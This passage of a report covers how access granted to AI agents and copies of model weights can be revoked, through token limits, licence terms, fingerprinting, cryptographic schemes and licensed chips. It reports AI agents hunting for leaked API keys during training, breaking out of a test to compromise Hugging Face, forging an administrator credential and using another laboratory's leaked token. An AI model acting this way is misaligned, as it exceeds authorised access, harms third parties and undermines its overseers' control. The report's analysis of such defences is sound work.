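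The paper proposes pushed notices as a partial solution. It also describes OpenID Provider Commands, which let a company's sign-in system directly tell another service to end a particular user's access. Both require the receiving service to take part and to identify which of its credentials came from the cancelled credential.

Because revocation may be late, South also recommends limiting how many operations a credential permits. An agent that sends ten requests a second can take 3,000 actions before a five-minute token expires, but a limit of 50 operations would stop it after five seconds. Verifiers have to count the operations to enforce this limit. If the agent uses copies of the credential at three verifiers that count separately, the effective limit is 150, so a strict limit needs a shared record that every verifier uses.

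*Provable Authority* (October 2026) goes further, proposing a new check before each action. Before an agent places an order, for example, the system looks up its current authority, checks that the evidence is recent enough, and reserves the amount against the agent's limits. It issues a single-use credential only after these steps. If the editor withdraws the agent's authority between two orders, the second order fails. Of these proposals, this one leaves the shortest window between revocation and loss of access, but it has the usual drawbacks of checking online.

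Older tools can already handle much of this within a single company. South recommends separating the component that intercepts each request from the one that decides whether to allow it, as NIST describes in its guide to attribute-based access control. If all of the publisher's services use the same decision component, an administrator can stop an agent across all of them by changing one rule, but the change won't affect a translation service run by another company, which doesn't use that component.

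The IETF is also working on WIMSE, which covers identity for programs that call one another across systems. The survey *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the payments company Block has combined WIMSE in production with OAuth and SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs short-lived identities, and describes this as one of the first real-world demonstrations that the approach is workable. Somebody still has to decide when to stop renewing a forgotten agent's identity. According to *AI Identity*, the Non-Human Identity Management Group, an industry body, holds that every such identity needs an entry in a central register and a named owner.

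South distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing the agent itself. An agent whose tokens no longer work may still have a registration, memberships and trusted connections that somebody could use to get new tokens. Companies already use the SCIM standard to create and delete employees' accounts across many services, and a draft would extend it to agents. Deleting an agent in one place would then remove it elsewhere, if every connected service carried out the instruction.

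### Services that hold other people's keys

Many delegations last longer than any agent, because a customer stores a key with another company and leaves it there. This happens with the gateway LiteLLM and with tools that connect agents to data through the Model Context Protocol. With these tools, the agent presents one token to the tool's server, and the server often uses a different credential to reach the service behind it. South noted in 2025 that the protocol had not fully standardised the connection between the server and that service. Cancelling the agent's token may therefore leave the server's credential active.

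Comet makes Opik, a platform for testing AI applications. Opik can have one model grade another's answers, so it needs API keys from the companies that run the models. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises Comet's disclosure of a breach. Between October 24 and 26, 2026, an intruder used an API key belonging to an inactive Comet account to enter several internal test workspaces. The account had no administrator rights, but the intruder obtained 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic.

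An AI provider noticed unusual activity and alerted Comet. Comet revoked the 29 keys, removed the inactive account from every workspace, replaced internal credentials and searched for other members who no longer belonged there. Based on its access logs, Comet said the intruder had not touched customers' data, accounts or provider keys. The incident illustrates South's point about removing identities, since the intruder got in through the inactive account.

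Brinsa, who runs a consultancy on AI risk, suggests that customers test a supplier by removing a user and then trying that user's old key. He also recommends a dedicated key for each such service, so that revoking it after a breach stops the tests but not the live application. The publisher then needs to know that the tests have stopped.

Some installations have no key to revoke. Open-source Opik comes with authentication turned off, and according to its security policy, operators should treat anyone who can reach it as an administrator. To shut someone out, the operator has to block them from the network or turn on a login.

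A breach can also begin at a company with which the key's owner has no contract. In November 2026, Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, reported that third-party API keys had been exposed after a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) advised administrators of affected workspaces on what to check. Each company in such a chain adds to the delay before a key's owner can act. If one company takes two days to warn the next, and that company takes another day to warn its customers, a thief has the key for at least three days, even if its owner cancels it as soon as the warning arrives.

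### Agents that find their own credentials

Agents can also use access that nobody gave them. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had searched GitHub for leaked API keys during training and used some that they found. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, describes the disclosure as one of six reports on misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. Others covered models that uploaded data publicly or got around network limits.

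OpenAI published the six reports with a framework for future disclosures. It had promised the framework less than two weeks earlier, after acknowledging that it had not told the public about an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Six reports that OpenAI selected itself can't show how often models behave this way. But they establish that a model can look for credentials without a person telling it to steal any, and GitGuardian's retests suggest that it will find many that still work.

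An agent can still have someone else's key after its operator cancels all the credentials it gave the agent. The operator can't cancel that key and may not know about it. The key's owner can cancel it, but sees only requests with a valid key and has no obvious reason to connect them with an AI company's training run. The agent can therefore keep using the key until the owner discovers the misuse or the operator blocks the agent from reaching the service.

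In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI's agents compromised the site's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure during internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud and obtained credentials for several internal systems. The agents also reached customers' environments at other AI infrastructure companies, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

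In a separate test the same day, another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. This was more serious than finding an ordinary token, because a signing key lets its holder create credentials that verifiers accept as genuine. An administrator who cancelled every credential the earlier agents had used would have missed the new one because it did not exist yet.

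| Access obtained | What it takes to cancel such access |
|---|---|
| Administrator-level access to cloud systems | Remove the role, end open sessions and look for accounts created with it |
| Credentials for internal systems | Replace each one at the system that accepts it |
| Signing-key material | Retire the key, so that every credential signed with it fails |
| Other organisations' exposed credentials | Notify the owners or issuers, who have to cancel them |

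OpenAI could deal with the first three on its own systems, but not the last. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI's response included identifying other third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents had used in the attack.

Agents can also pass credentials to one another without planning to. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left where anyone could read it. The institute had authorised the agents to attack only a simulated network, and OpenAI lists the use of the token as one of two unsanctioned actions in those runs. Shutting down the other laboratory's agent would not have disabled the token. Someone would have had to know that the agent had left it there and cancel it at GitHub.

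## Model weights and licences once a copy has left

GitHub can cancel a token that an agent left in public, because every use of the token goes through GitHub's servers. No one can cancel a copy of a model's weights this way, because the copy works without any such server. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, and a thief who broke into a provider's systems might take the weights of a hosted model.

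*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. It begins with a case in which the developer still had control. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two Claude models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. If it had published the weights, it could have shut down its own service but not the copies other people had downloaded.

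### The argument that nobody can recall a copy

The usual argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who holds digital data can copy it exactly, and the original stays the same.
2. Someone can revoke access only if each use has to pass a verifier that they control.
3. Weights run on any suitable machine without contacting a verifier.
4. Therefore, nobody can recall a copy of the weights that has left the developer's control.

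Premises 2 and 3 imply that nobody can cancel the copy remotely, but they don't rule out recovering it. If weights could exist in only one place, like a painting, a court could order their return. Premise 1 makes this unlikely to work, but the argument also needs the rarely stated assumption that nobody can find every copy. That is close to certain for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It is less certain in the first hours after a theft, when the thief may have one copy on one rented server.

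Copying model weights can leave a trace, contrary to some versions of premise 1. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours, and a company that watches its network could notice. Once a thief has the file, though, the developer can't see it being copied to a second disk.

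Three everyday cases help test the premises. If a hotel guest clones a key card, the copy works as well as the original, so premise 1 holds. But the hotel can still revoke the guest's access because it controls the lock. Even without a network connection, many hotel locks stop accepting the old code when the next guest uses a newly coded card.

A former tenant with a duplicate metal key is harder to shut out. The landlord can't block one key without replacing the lock and giving everyone else a new key, much as an issuer does when it retires a signing key. This supports premise 2, because the landlord succeeds by controlling the lock.

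If someone copies a model's weights without permission, the owner can sue, but that person can still run the model the same day on any sufficiently powerful hardware. The copy is identical to the original, though few people have the hardware to run the largest models.

Premise 3 is the most open to challenge because it describes how developers distribute weights today, which they might be able to change with legal terms, software or special hardware.

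Many users prefer models that the developer cannot withdraw. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* cites two Claude models that Anthropic retired in June 2026. Applications that used them had to move to another model or break, while companies running open weights on their own machines faced no such deadline. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on leading closed models blocked its reverse engineering because they misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. This independence also helps people with bad intentions. Anthropic could ban accounts that used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development, but nobody can ban people from using a model on their own computers.

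### What ending a licence does

A model licence gives legal permission to use the weights. Ending it withdraws the permission and leaves the file as it was.

The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page permits anyone to use, copy, modify and sell the model, subject to conditions. A company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to purely internal use, so if the publisher runs Kimi K3 on its own servers to summarise manuscripts for its editors, its main obligations are to obey the law and keep the copyright notice on any copies.

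Moonshot AI's licence has no termination clause and no duty to delete anything. A company that breaks a condition probably loses its permission, since Moonshot AI grants it only on those conditions, but the text doesn't set out what happens next.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets Meta end the agreement if the user breaches any term, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. If a user sues anyone, claiming that the model infringes the user's own rights, the user's licences end automatically on the day of filing. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* repeats the clause on breach and deletion.

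The duty to delete is hard to enforce because the Llama 3.2 agreement gives Meta no right to inspect the user's machines and doesn't require proof of deletion. Under the agreement, users also own the modifications they make, so a company that has trained Llama further on its own data could dispute how much of the result it has to delete. Ending one company's licence also doesn't affect the licences of the thousands of others who accepted the same terms.

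Muse Glimmer, a smaller Meta model from August 2026, is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The licence's standard text makes the copyright permission perpetual and irrevocable for users who keep to its conditions, so Meta can't legally withdraw that permission from them.

Hosted access comes with different terms, even for the same family of models. Databricks, a data company that hosts Kimi models for its customers, has terms that let it suspend or terminate a customer's access immediately, which it can do itself by refusing requests.

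| Terms | Who can end the permission | What the user must then do | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 licence | Nobody named in the text | Nothing specified | Nothing |
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 licences | Meta, after a breach | Delete the model and stop using it | Nothing, unless the user complies |
| Apache 2.0, for Muse Glimmer | Nobody, while the user keeps to the conditions | Nothing | Nothing |
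| Databricks' terms for hosted Kimi models | Databricks | Nothing | Requests sent through Databricks |

A user can therefore lose permission to use a model but still be able to run it, as may happen when someone breaches the Llama licence and keeps a working copy. The reverse may happen when the provider of a hosted service fails and its customers lose access to a model they still have permission to use. Terminating a licence matters even less after a theft, because the thief never had one.

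### Pressure that remains

A developer can still sue someone who keeps using a model without permission, but first has to find that person and prove what they are running. Meta's agreement sends such disputes to the courts of California. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training process, not a person, sets the numbers. If copyright doesn't protect them, the developer may have to rely on contract, which binds only people who accepted the terms.

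Legal pressure works best on companies that sell access to a model, because they advertise what they run and have revenue to lose. On the day Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Their names were public, so Moonshot AI could contact any that needed a separate agreement. Meta has set a similar $20 million threshold for Muse Spark Open, its large open-weight model from October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

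The developer can also ask websites and uploaders to take copies down. In May 2026, Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, an open-source project that removes models' trained refusals. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that Heretic removed its modified Llama models from every repository it controlled. The notice couldn't remove copies that other people had already downloaded or had uploaded themselves.

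Developers often make removal harder by offering weights in several places. Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* lists Hugging Face and download services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta also gave the model extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without outside safeguards. This precaution is sensible because Meta can't intervene later, but users can retrain open weights to remove refusals, as Heretic does.

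Finally, the developer can refuse updates and support, which hurts a company that depends on the newest model. The developer can also attach stricter terms to each new release, as Moonshot AI did between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. K2's licence required only that very large products display the model's name, and K3's terms didn't change what K2 users had already received. A model without updates keeps working, but it grows less useful as its knowledge becomes outdated and better models appear.

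### Checks that run on the user's own machine

The developer could try to add the missing verifier in software. Many commercial programs contact a licence server when they start and refuse to run if it doesn't approve. A developer could distribute a model inside such a program, with the rule:

output = M(x) if the permission is valid for x; otherwise no output

Here M is the model and x is the prompt. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) explains why this fails against a user who can inspect the program. The model and the check are separate pieces of code, so the user can find where the program chooses between the two outcomes, remove the choice and keep the model.

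Encrypted weights are useless to a thief who lacks the decryption key. But a normal processor must hold the decrypted weights in memory to run the model, and whoever controls the machine can read its memory. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, takes some of that control away from the machine's owner.

Cheng and colleagues propose something more ambitious, a model that gives good answers only with a secret input made for each prompt. It would work as follows:

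1. The user's machine computes h(x), a short code that commits the user to the prompt x and can keep its content private, and sends the code to the model's owner.
2. If the owner approves, it computes a permission p from h(x) and a secret key, and returns p.
3. The user runs the altered model on x and p together.

The model's answer must be within a small distance, ε_utility, of the original model's answer when the permission is right, and further from it than a larger limit, ε_robust, when the permission is wrong. The permission check must also be so mixed into the model's calculations that removing it would destroy what the model has learned.

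If this worked, the owner could revoke a downloaded model by declining the next request. As with any online lookup, revocation would take effect quickly, but the model would stop working whenever the owner's server went down.

The proposal comes with three theorems about what is possible. No scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. A secure scheme exists if developers can apply indistinguishability obfuscation to the model and nobody can forge permissions. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers have worked out how to do this on paper, but it takes far too much computation for a program as large as a language model.

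The third theorem concerns customers who pay for every answer. Anyone who collects enough authorised answers can train an imitation that needs no permission. Under the theorem's assumptions, this many are enough:

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

N is the number of answers, ε the error the imitator will tolerate, δ the chance of failure, and d a measure of how complex the possible models are. C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, so the formula gives no actual limit for Kimi K3. It does show that halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many answers. It ignores the computing power needed to train the imitation. An owner could limit how many answers each customer gets, but several customers could pool theirs.

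*Training AI to be Loyal* (Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) extended the idea to models that a community owns and governs together. Tyagi and Viswanath call the combination of open access and owner control a "seeming impossibility". The description is fair for the strict version, for which no practical construction exists.

### Fingerprints

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, drops the check before each use and is meant to detect misuse afterwards. The owner trains the model to give particular responses to secret questions, which together form a fingerprint. An owner who suspects that a service is running the model without permission sends it some of the questions and compares its answers with the trained responses.

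Suppose an unrelated model has a one in a thousand chance of giving the expected response to any one question. If the chances are independent, the chance of three accidental matches in a row is one in a billion. Three matches could therefore be strong evidence in court. A developer that gives each customer a differently marked copy could also find out whose copy leaked.

OML 1.0 adds a financial penalty by requiring users to deposit collateral, which they forfeit if caught using the model without paying. For a company that has deposited $100,000 and could save $5,000 by cheating, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection exceeds 5 per cent. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security", because the owner acts after the misuse. The penalty can protect the owner's income, but it can't stop a harmful answer before the model produces it, as their own definition of a "loyal" model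 requires. It also can't penalise a thief who has deposited nothing.

The scheme depends on fingerprints surviving attempts to remove them. Results for ordinary changes to a model are encouraging. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tested a method of adding fingerprints and found that they still worked after quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Most of the models also kept their fingerprints after further training on two unrelated datasets.

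Deliberate attacks do much better. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) tests attacks on the way the owner checks a fingerprint, and reports almost complete success against most existing methods, with little loss in the model's usefulness. For example, some methods use questions that look like strings of random characters, so a dishonest host can recognise and block them without changing the weights. In the example above, if filtering cuts the chance of detection from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected penalty falls to $1,000, which is less than the host gains by cheating.

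Even crude interference with the test questions can defeat a fingerprint. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a test that randomly deleted 5 or 10 per cent of the characters in each question. The ProFlingo method failed after slight deletions, while one that spread its secret across a dialogue template held up better. A third, HashChain, was stable on Meta's Llama 2 but did poorly on Llama 3. EverTracer's own method showed the opposite pattern, and the cause is unknown. An owner therefore can't assume that a fingerprint tested on one model will work on another.

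Fingerprints remain useful against a careless host or a company that repackages someone else's model and sells it openly, but not against a private copy, which the model's owner cannot query.

### Programs that can run only once

Cryptographers have studied the more general problem of giving someone a program while limiting how often they can run it. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) defines a program that works on a single input of the user's choice, reveals nothing except the result, and then "self destructs". A k-time program allows k uses.

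Software alone can't limit how many times a program is run, because the user could run a copy and keep the original. The limit has to rely on something the user can't copy, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that a very simple device is enough. The device holds two secret keys, k₀ and k₁. The user gives it a single bit, 0 or 1, and it releases the matching key and destroys itself, so the other key is lost.

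Suppose a program takes a three-bit input. The owner encrypts every step of the program and supplies three devices, one for each bit. A user who wants the result for 101 takes k₁ from the first device, k₀ from the second and k₁ from the third. Those three keys unlock only one path through the encrypted program. To get the result for 100, the user would also need k₀ from the third device, but that key no longer exists. Copying the encrypted program doesn't help, because each copy needs the same missing key.

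Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this method can convert any standard program efficiently, in the theoretical sense that the computation required grows at a manageable rate. The proof assumes that someone makes such devices and that nobody can open one and read both keys. According to *One-Time Programs* (2022), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, the required hardware doesn't exist in practice. The post describes an attempt to use the hardware already in phones and cloud services instead.

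Language models would need an enormous number of these devices. Kimi K3 reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of about 160,000, and each piece takes 18 bits to specify, so a prompt of 1,000 pieces would use up 18,000 devices. The size of the encrypted program would be a bigger problem. A common method needs about 32 bytes for each encrypted logical step. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each piece of text, so even if each parameter needed only one step, producing one piece would take 3.3 terabytes of encrypted program, twice the size of the whole model. Multiplication takes many steps, so the true figure would be much higher, and the owner would have to prepare a new encrypted program for every use.

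A use limit also doesn't let the owner revoke uses already supplied. If the publisher received a program good for 1,000 summaries and had used 200, the owner couldn't cancel the other 800 and could only decline to supply more.

### Leasing a program as a quantum state

Quantum physics offers another way to attack premise 1, since nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Ananth and La Placa (2020), in *Secure Software Leasing*, used this to define a program that a customer could verifiably return. The owner creates a secret key and turns the program into a quantum state, which the customer uses to run the program on chosen inputs. When the lease ends, the customer sends the state back and the owner checks it with the secret key. If the state is valid, the customer shouldn't have a working copy left.

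If the program gives the right answer almost every time, reading the answer barely disturbs the state, so a used state should still pass the owner's check with high probability. *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (2021) points out that the definition doesn't explicitly guarantee this.

The security guarantee for leasing prevents a customer from returning a valid state while keeping a second one that works when run by the official procedure. The customer might still keep something that works by a different procedure, so cryptographers regard leasing as weaker than full copy protection. Licence servers have a similar problem when users can alter the software that runs a program.

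A lease is pointless if the customer can reconstruct the program from its answers, so only programs that can't be reconstructed this way, called unlearnable programs, are worth leasing. Ananth and La Placa prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no leasing scheme can work for every class of unlearnable programs, even if both sides start from a trusted public string. Schemes can still exist for particular classes. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) gives one for programs that calculate a value and report whether it matches a target, much as a password check does. Its proof treats a cryptographic hash function as a perfectly random function. *Secure Software Leasing from Standard Assumptions* (2020) relies on more conventional assumptions but still needs the trusted public string.

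A password check is far simpler than a language model with trillions of parameters. The customer would also need a quantum computer that could run the model and preserve its state for the whole lease, and no existing machine is close to doing this.

### How much hardware a copy needs

The strongest practical reply to the copyability argument is that most people who download a large model can't run it. If only a few data centres have suitable machines, the companies that own them could act as the missing verifier. The evidence from recent models is mixed.

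| Model | Parameters | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | 30 billion | A laptop |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | 816 billion, 42 billion active at a time | Two Apple M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktops |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active at a time | Eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X processors |

Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Meta designed the Muse Glimmer family for laptops, which puts it beyond any control that depends on data centres. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a far larger model that runs on desktop computers, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* confirms that two desktop computers are enough to run it.

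Kimi K3 fits the objection better. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the open-source model-serving project vLLM, recommends a server with eight of the newest processors. The previous model needed half as many B300 processors, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, so the requirements for Moonshot AI's largest model are rising. Kimi K3 is also capable enough to be worth controlling. In Moonshot AI's own tests, reported in *Kimi K3*, it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It scored lower than Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, with 43.5 against 53.3 without tools.

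But a user doesn't have to own the machines. On July 28, 2026, the day after the release, the cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 rented Nvidia H100s, an older processor that isn't on vLLM's list for the model. The service was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. The machines cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for 30 days of continuous use. Hyperstack was advertising its own product, but a small company or a criminal group could afford even several times that price.

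The objection is more convincing for large-scale use. Running 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 on Hyperstack's configuration would take 32,000 processors and cost $64,000 an hour. Few people could pay for that, and fewer could hide it. Control over hardware could therefore prevent someone with stolen weights from serving millions of customers or running a very large group of agents, but it would do little about a single copy.

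Even at that scale, a cloud company has to know what its customers are running. It can see that somebody has rented 32 processors, but it can't necessarily tell Kimi K3 from another large model without inspecting the customer's work. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. Such controls would have to last for a long time, because Kimi K3's weights fit on a single two-terabyte disk, and someone who can't get the processors this year can keep the disk until processors are cheaper.

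## Permission enforced by hardware

Someone with Kimi K3's weights on a disk still needs processors to run them, and a processor is much harder to copy than a file. It can hold a secret that its owner can't read, such as a cryptographic key set in the factory. It can also contain a circuit that stops it from working without a valid permission, so that the verifier moves with the machine.

But the owner still has the device. They can keep it off the network, so that a command to stop never arrives, and they can work on it in a laboratory for months. A server can count a thief's wrong guesses at an API key and block the sender, but nobody else is watching when the owner works on the chip in a laboratory.

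A developer can use such hardware to protect a single model by encrypting its weights and giving the decryption key only to approved machines. A government or chipmaker could make the processor itself require a licence, which would affect every model that runs on it.

### Releasing the key to an approved machine

Suppose the publisher wants to run a commercial model in its own server room because its manuscripts are confidential, but the developer doesn't want the publisher to be able to copy the weights. They can use a secure enclave, which keeps code and keys out of reach of the machine's owner. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes an enclave made up of a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) and the graphics processor (GPU) that does most of the model's calculations. The publisher's staff can run the service but can't read the model.

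Before sending the key, the developer needs evidence that the enclave is genuine. Remote attestation provides it in the form of a signed report from the hardware, stating what device it is and what software it runs. Each GPU has a private signing key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture and that no software on the machine can read. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the procedure, which for the publisher would go as follows:

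1. The developer builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and puts the decryption key on a key server with a policy for releasing it.
2. The publisher starts this software in a protected virtual machine on its own hardware.
3. A verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use.
4. The main processor and the GPU produce signed evidence of their own state and of the software, tied to the nonce.
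5. The verifier checks the evidence against a list of approved values.
6. If everything matches, the key server sends the key to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The nonce stops the publisher from recording a good report and sending it again from an altered machine. The verifier also rejects a machine with unexpected firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a chip), disabled security features or a revoked certificate. If someone extracted the signing key from one GPU, Nvidia could revoke that GPU's certificate, and verifiers would stop accepting its reports.

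The publisher can copy the encrypted file as often as it likes, but a copy is useless on an unapproved machine. The developer therefore regains a verifier that every user has to pass, which it must lose according to the usual argument about copies.

Whether a developer can revoke access depends partly on who controls the key server. Nvidia's procedure puts the server on local premises, which suits a customer that wants to keep working when its internet connection fails. But if the publisher can disconnect the server from the developer, it can also block a revocation. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* treats the key-release authority as a separate role and offers no protection against a compromised administrator in that role. A developer that wants to be able to revoke access should probably run the key server itself and accept that the publisher can't restart the model while they are disconnected.

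### Stopping a model that already has its key

Suppose the developer ends the agreement and changes the policy so that the key server refuses the publisher. The next time the publisher starts the virtual machine, the machine gets no key and can't decrypt the weights.

A virtual machine that is already running has the key and the decrypted weights in memory. Nvidia describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", so the model keeps answering requests after access is revoked. If the publisher restarts its servers every four weeks and last did so on Sunday, the model can run for almost four more weeks. If the publisher never restarts them, the model can run until the power fails or the hardware breaks.

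Large services restart more often than this suggests. They commonly run many copies of a program in containers, which are lightweight packages of software, and start more copies when demand rises. In Nvidia's procedure for containers, each new container has to pass attestation and request the key. After a revocation, existing copies would keep running, but the service could no longer add copies or replace those that crashed.

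Nvidia lets the operator of the hardware power off the machine or block its network, which ends a running session at once. If the operator is a cloud company, the developer can ask it to do this. Here the operator is the publisher, the party the developer wants to stop.

The developer can close this gap in advance, because it writes the software inside the enclave. The program could request a new permission every hour and erase the weights from memory if none arrived, which would cut the longest revocation window to an hour, as with a one-hour token. The publisher couldn't simply remove the check, since altered software would fail attestation at the next start. The program would need a clock that the publisher can't slow down or set back, or it could count answers and stop after, say, 10,000. Either way, a long outage of the key server would cut off a customer in good standing.

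Nvidia's protection doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels (clues such as a chip's power use). An attacker who extracted the decrypted weights once would have an ordinary copy that no key server could disable. A flaw in the developer's own software could also expose the weights.

### Chips that need a licence

Encryption can't restrict the use of weights that are already public, such as Kimi K3's. A processor could restrict their use only if it required permission for every model it ran.

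In 2024, two American research organisations proposed giving each data-centre chip a security module that would block it from running without a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The proposal was mainly a way to enforce US limits on exporting AI chips. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND called it offline licensing. *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), used the name "operating licenses" and compared them to the product keys that unlock commercial software.

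James Petrie has since worked out two detailed designs. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, described a version that a firmware update could add to existing chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, described circuits for new ones. In the 2025 design, a licence works like this:

1. The chip permanently stores the regulator's public key.
2. The chip generates a new random number, and its owner sends the number to the regulator.
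3. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and returns it.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number, and adds the licensed amount to a counter.
5. The counter goes down as the chip works.
6. At zero the chip stops, and it does no more work until it receives another valid licence.

The owner can't use a licence twice, because the chip produces a different number each time. The messages can travel by e-mail or on a storage device, so the chip never has to be online. The chip holds only a public key, so an attacker who takes it apart finds no secret that would help to forge a licence.

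In the firmware version, the regulator gives each licence a serial number and names the chip it is for. The chip records the highest serial number it has used and rejects any licence whose number isn't higher. This version normally uses no random number.

The designs also differ in what the counter measures. Petrie's firmware version counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they closely track how long the chip has been running. The sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for just under seven days on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead, so that nobody could complete a training run above a certain size without asking for more. The aim is to give governments or an international body a "pause button" for chips already in service.

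### A 30-day licence

Suppose a company loads a 30-day licence into a chip on June 1, which is about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles on the chip above. On June 3 the regulator learns that the company has secretly passed the chip to a buyer who isn't allowed to have it. The regulator can't cancel the licence, because the chip may be in a shielded room with no network connection. The regulator can only refuse to issue the next licence, so the chip keeps running until July 1.

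In this scheme, the regulator revokes a licence by not renewing it. The licence had 28 days left when the regulator found out, and would have had the full 30 if the regulator had found out just after issuing it. Petrie calls the arrangement a deadman's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go, and argues that nothing else works for a chip in an unknown location.

The owner may be able to extend the window. In the firmware version, a company that has saved three unused 30-day licences can run its chip for 90 days after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand a signed report from the chip, showing that it has used its old licences, before they issue more. Random numbers make saving licences harder but don't rule it out. If each licence adds 30 days to the time left on the counter, an owner who obtains a second one early, perhaps by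 falsely reporting a power cut, has up to 60 days. The chip could prevent this by capping the counter at 30 days.

A licence for an amount of computation can also last longer than the regulator intended. If it covers 30 days of computation at full speed, an owner who runs the chip at half speed has 60 days. That may be acceptable if the aim is to prevent very large training runs, because total computation is what matters there. It is worse if the aim is to stop a stolen model from answering questions.

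Shorter licences would shorten the window, but they need more from the chip and the regulator. The firmware-based version records each used licence by burning fuses, which can't be reused. A current chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one licence per fuse, each licence has to last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Restarts use up fuses too, because the chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off.

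The 2025 design needs no such record, but each chip has many separate circuits, and each circuit needs its own licence. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 circuits each and two licences a day for every circuit. That requires about 23,000 signatures a second, compared with about 390 for 30-day licences. A large company could manage either rate.

Interruptions are a more serious problem. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection to the regulator. But the counter returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If a storm cuts both the electricity and the internet at a data centre, its chips won't run when the electricity comes back until somebody gets new licences to them, however much time was left on the old ones.

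### Making the switch hard to remove

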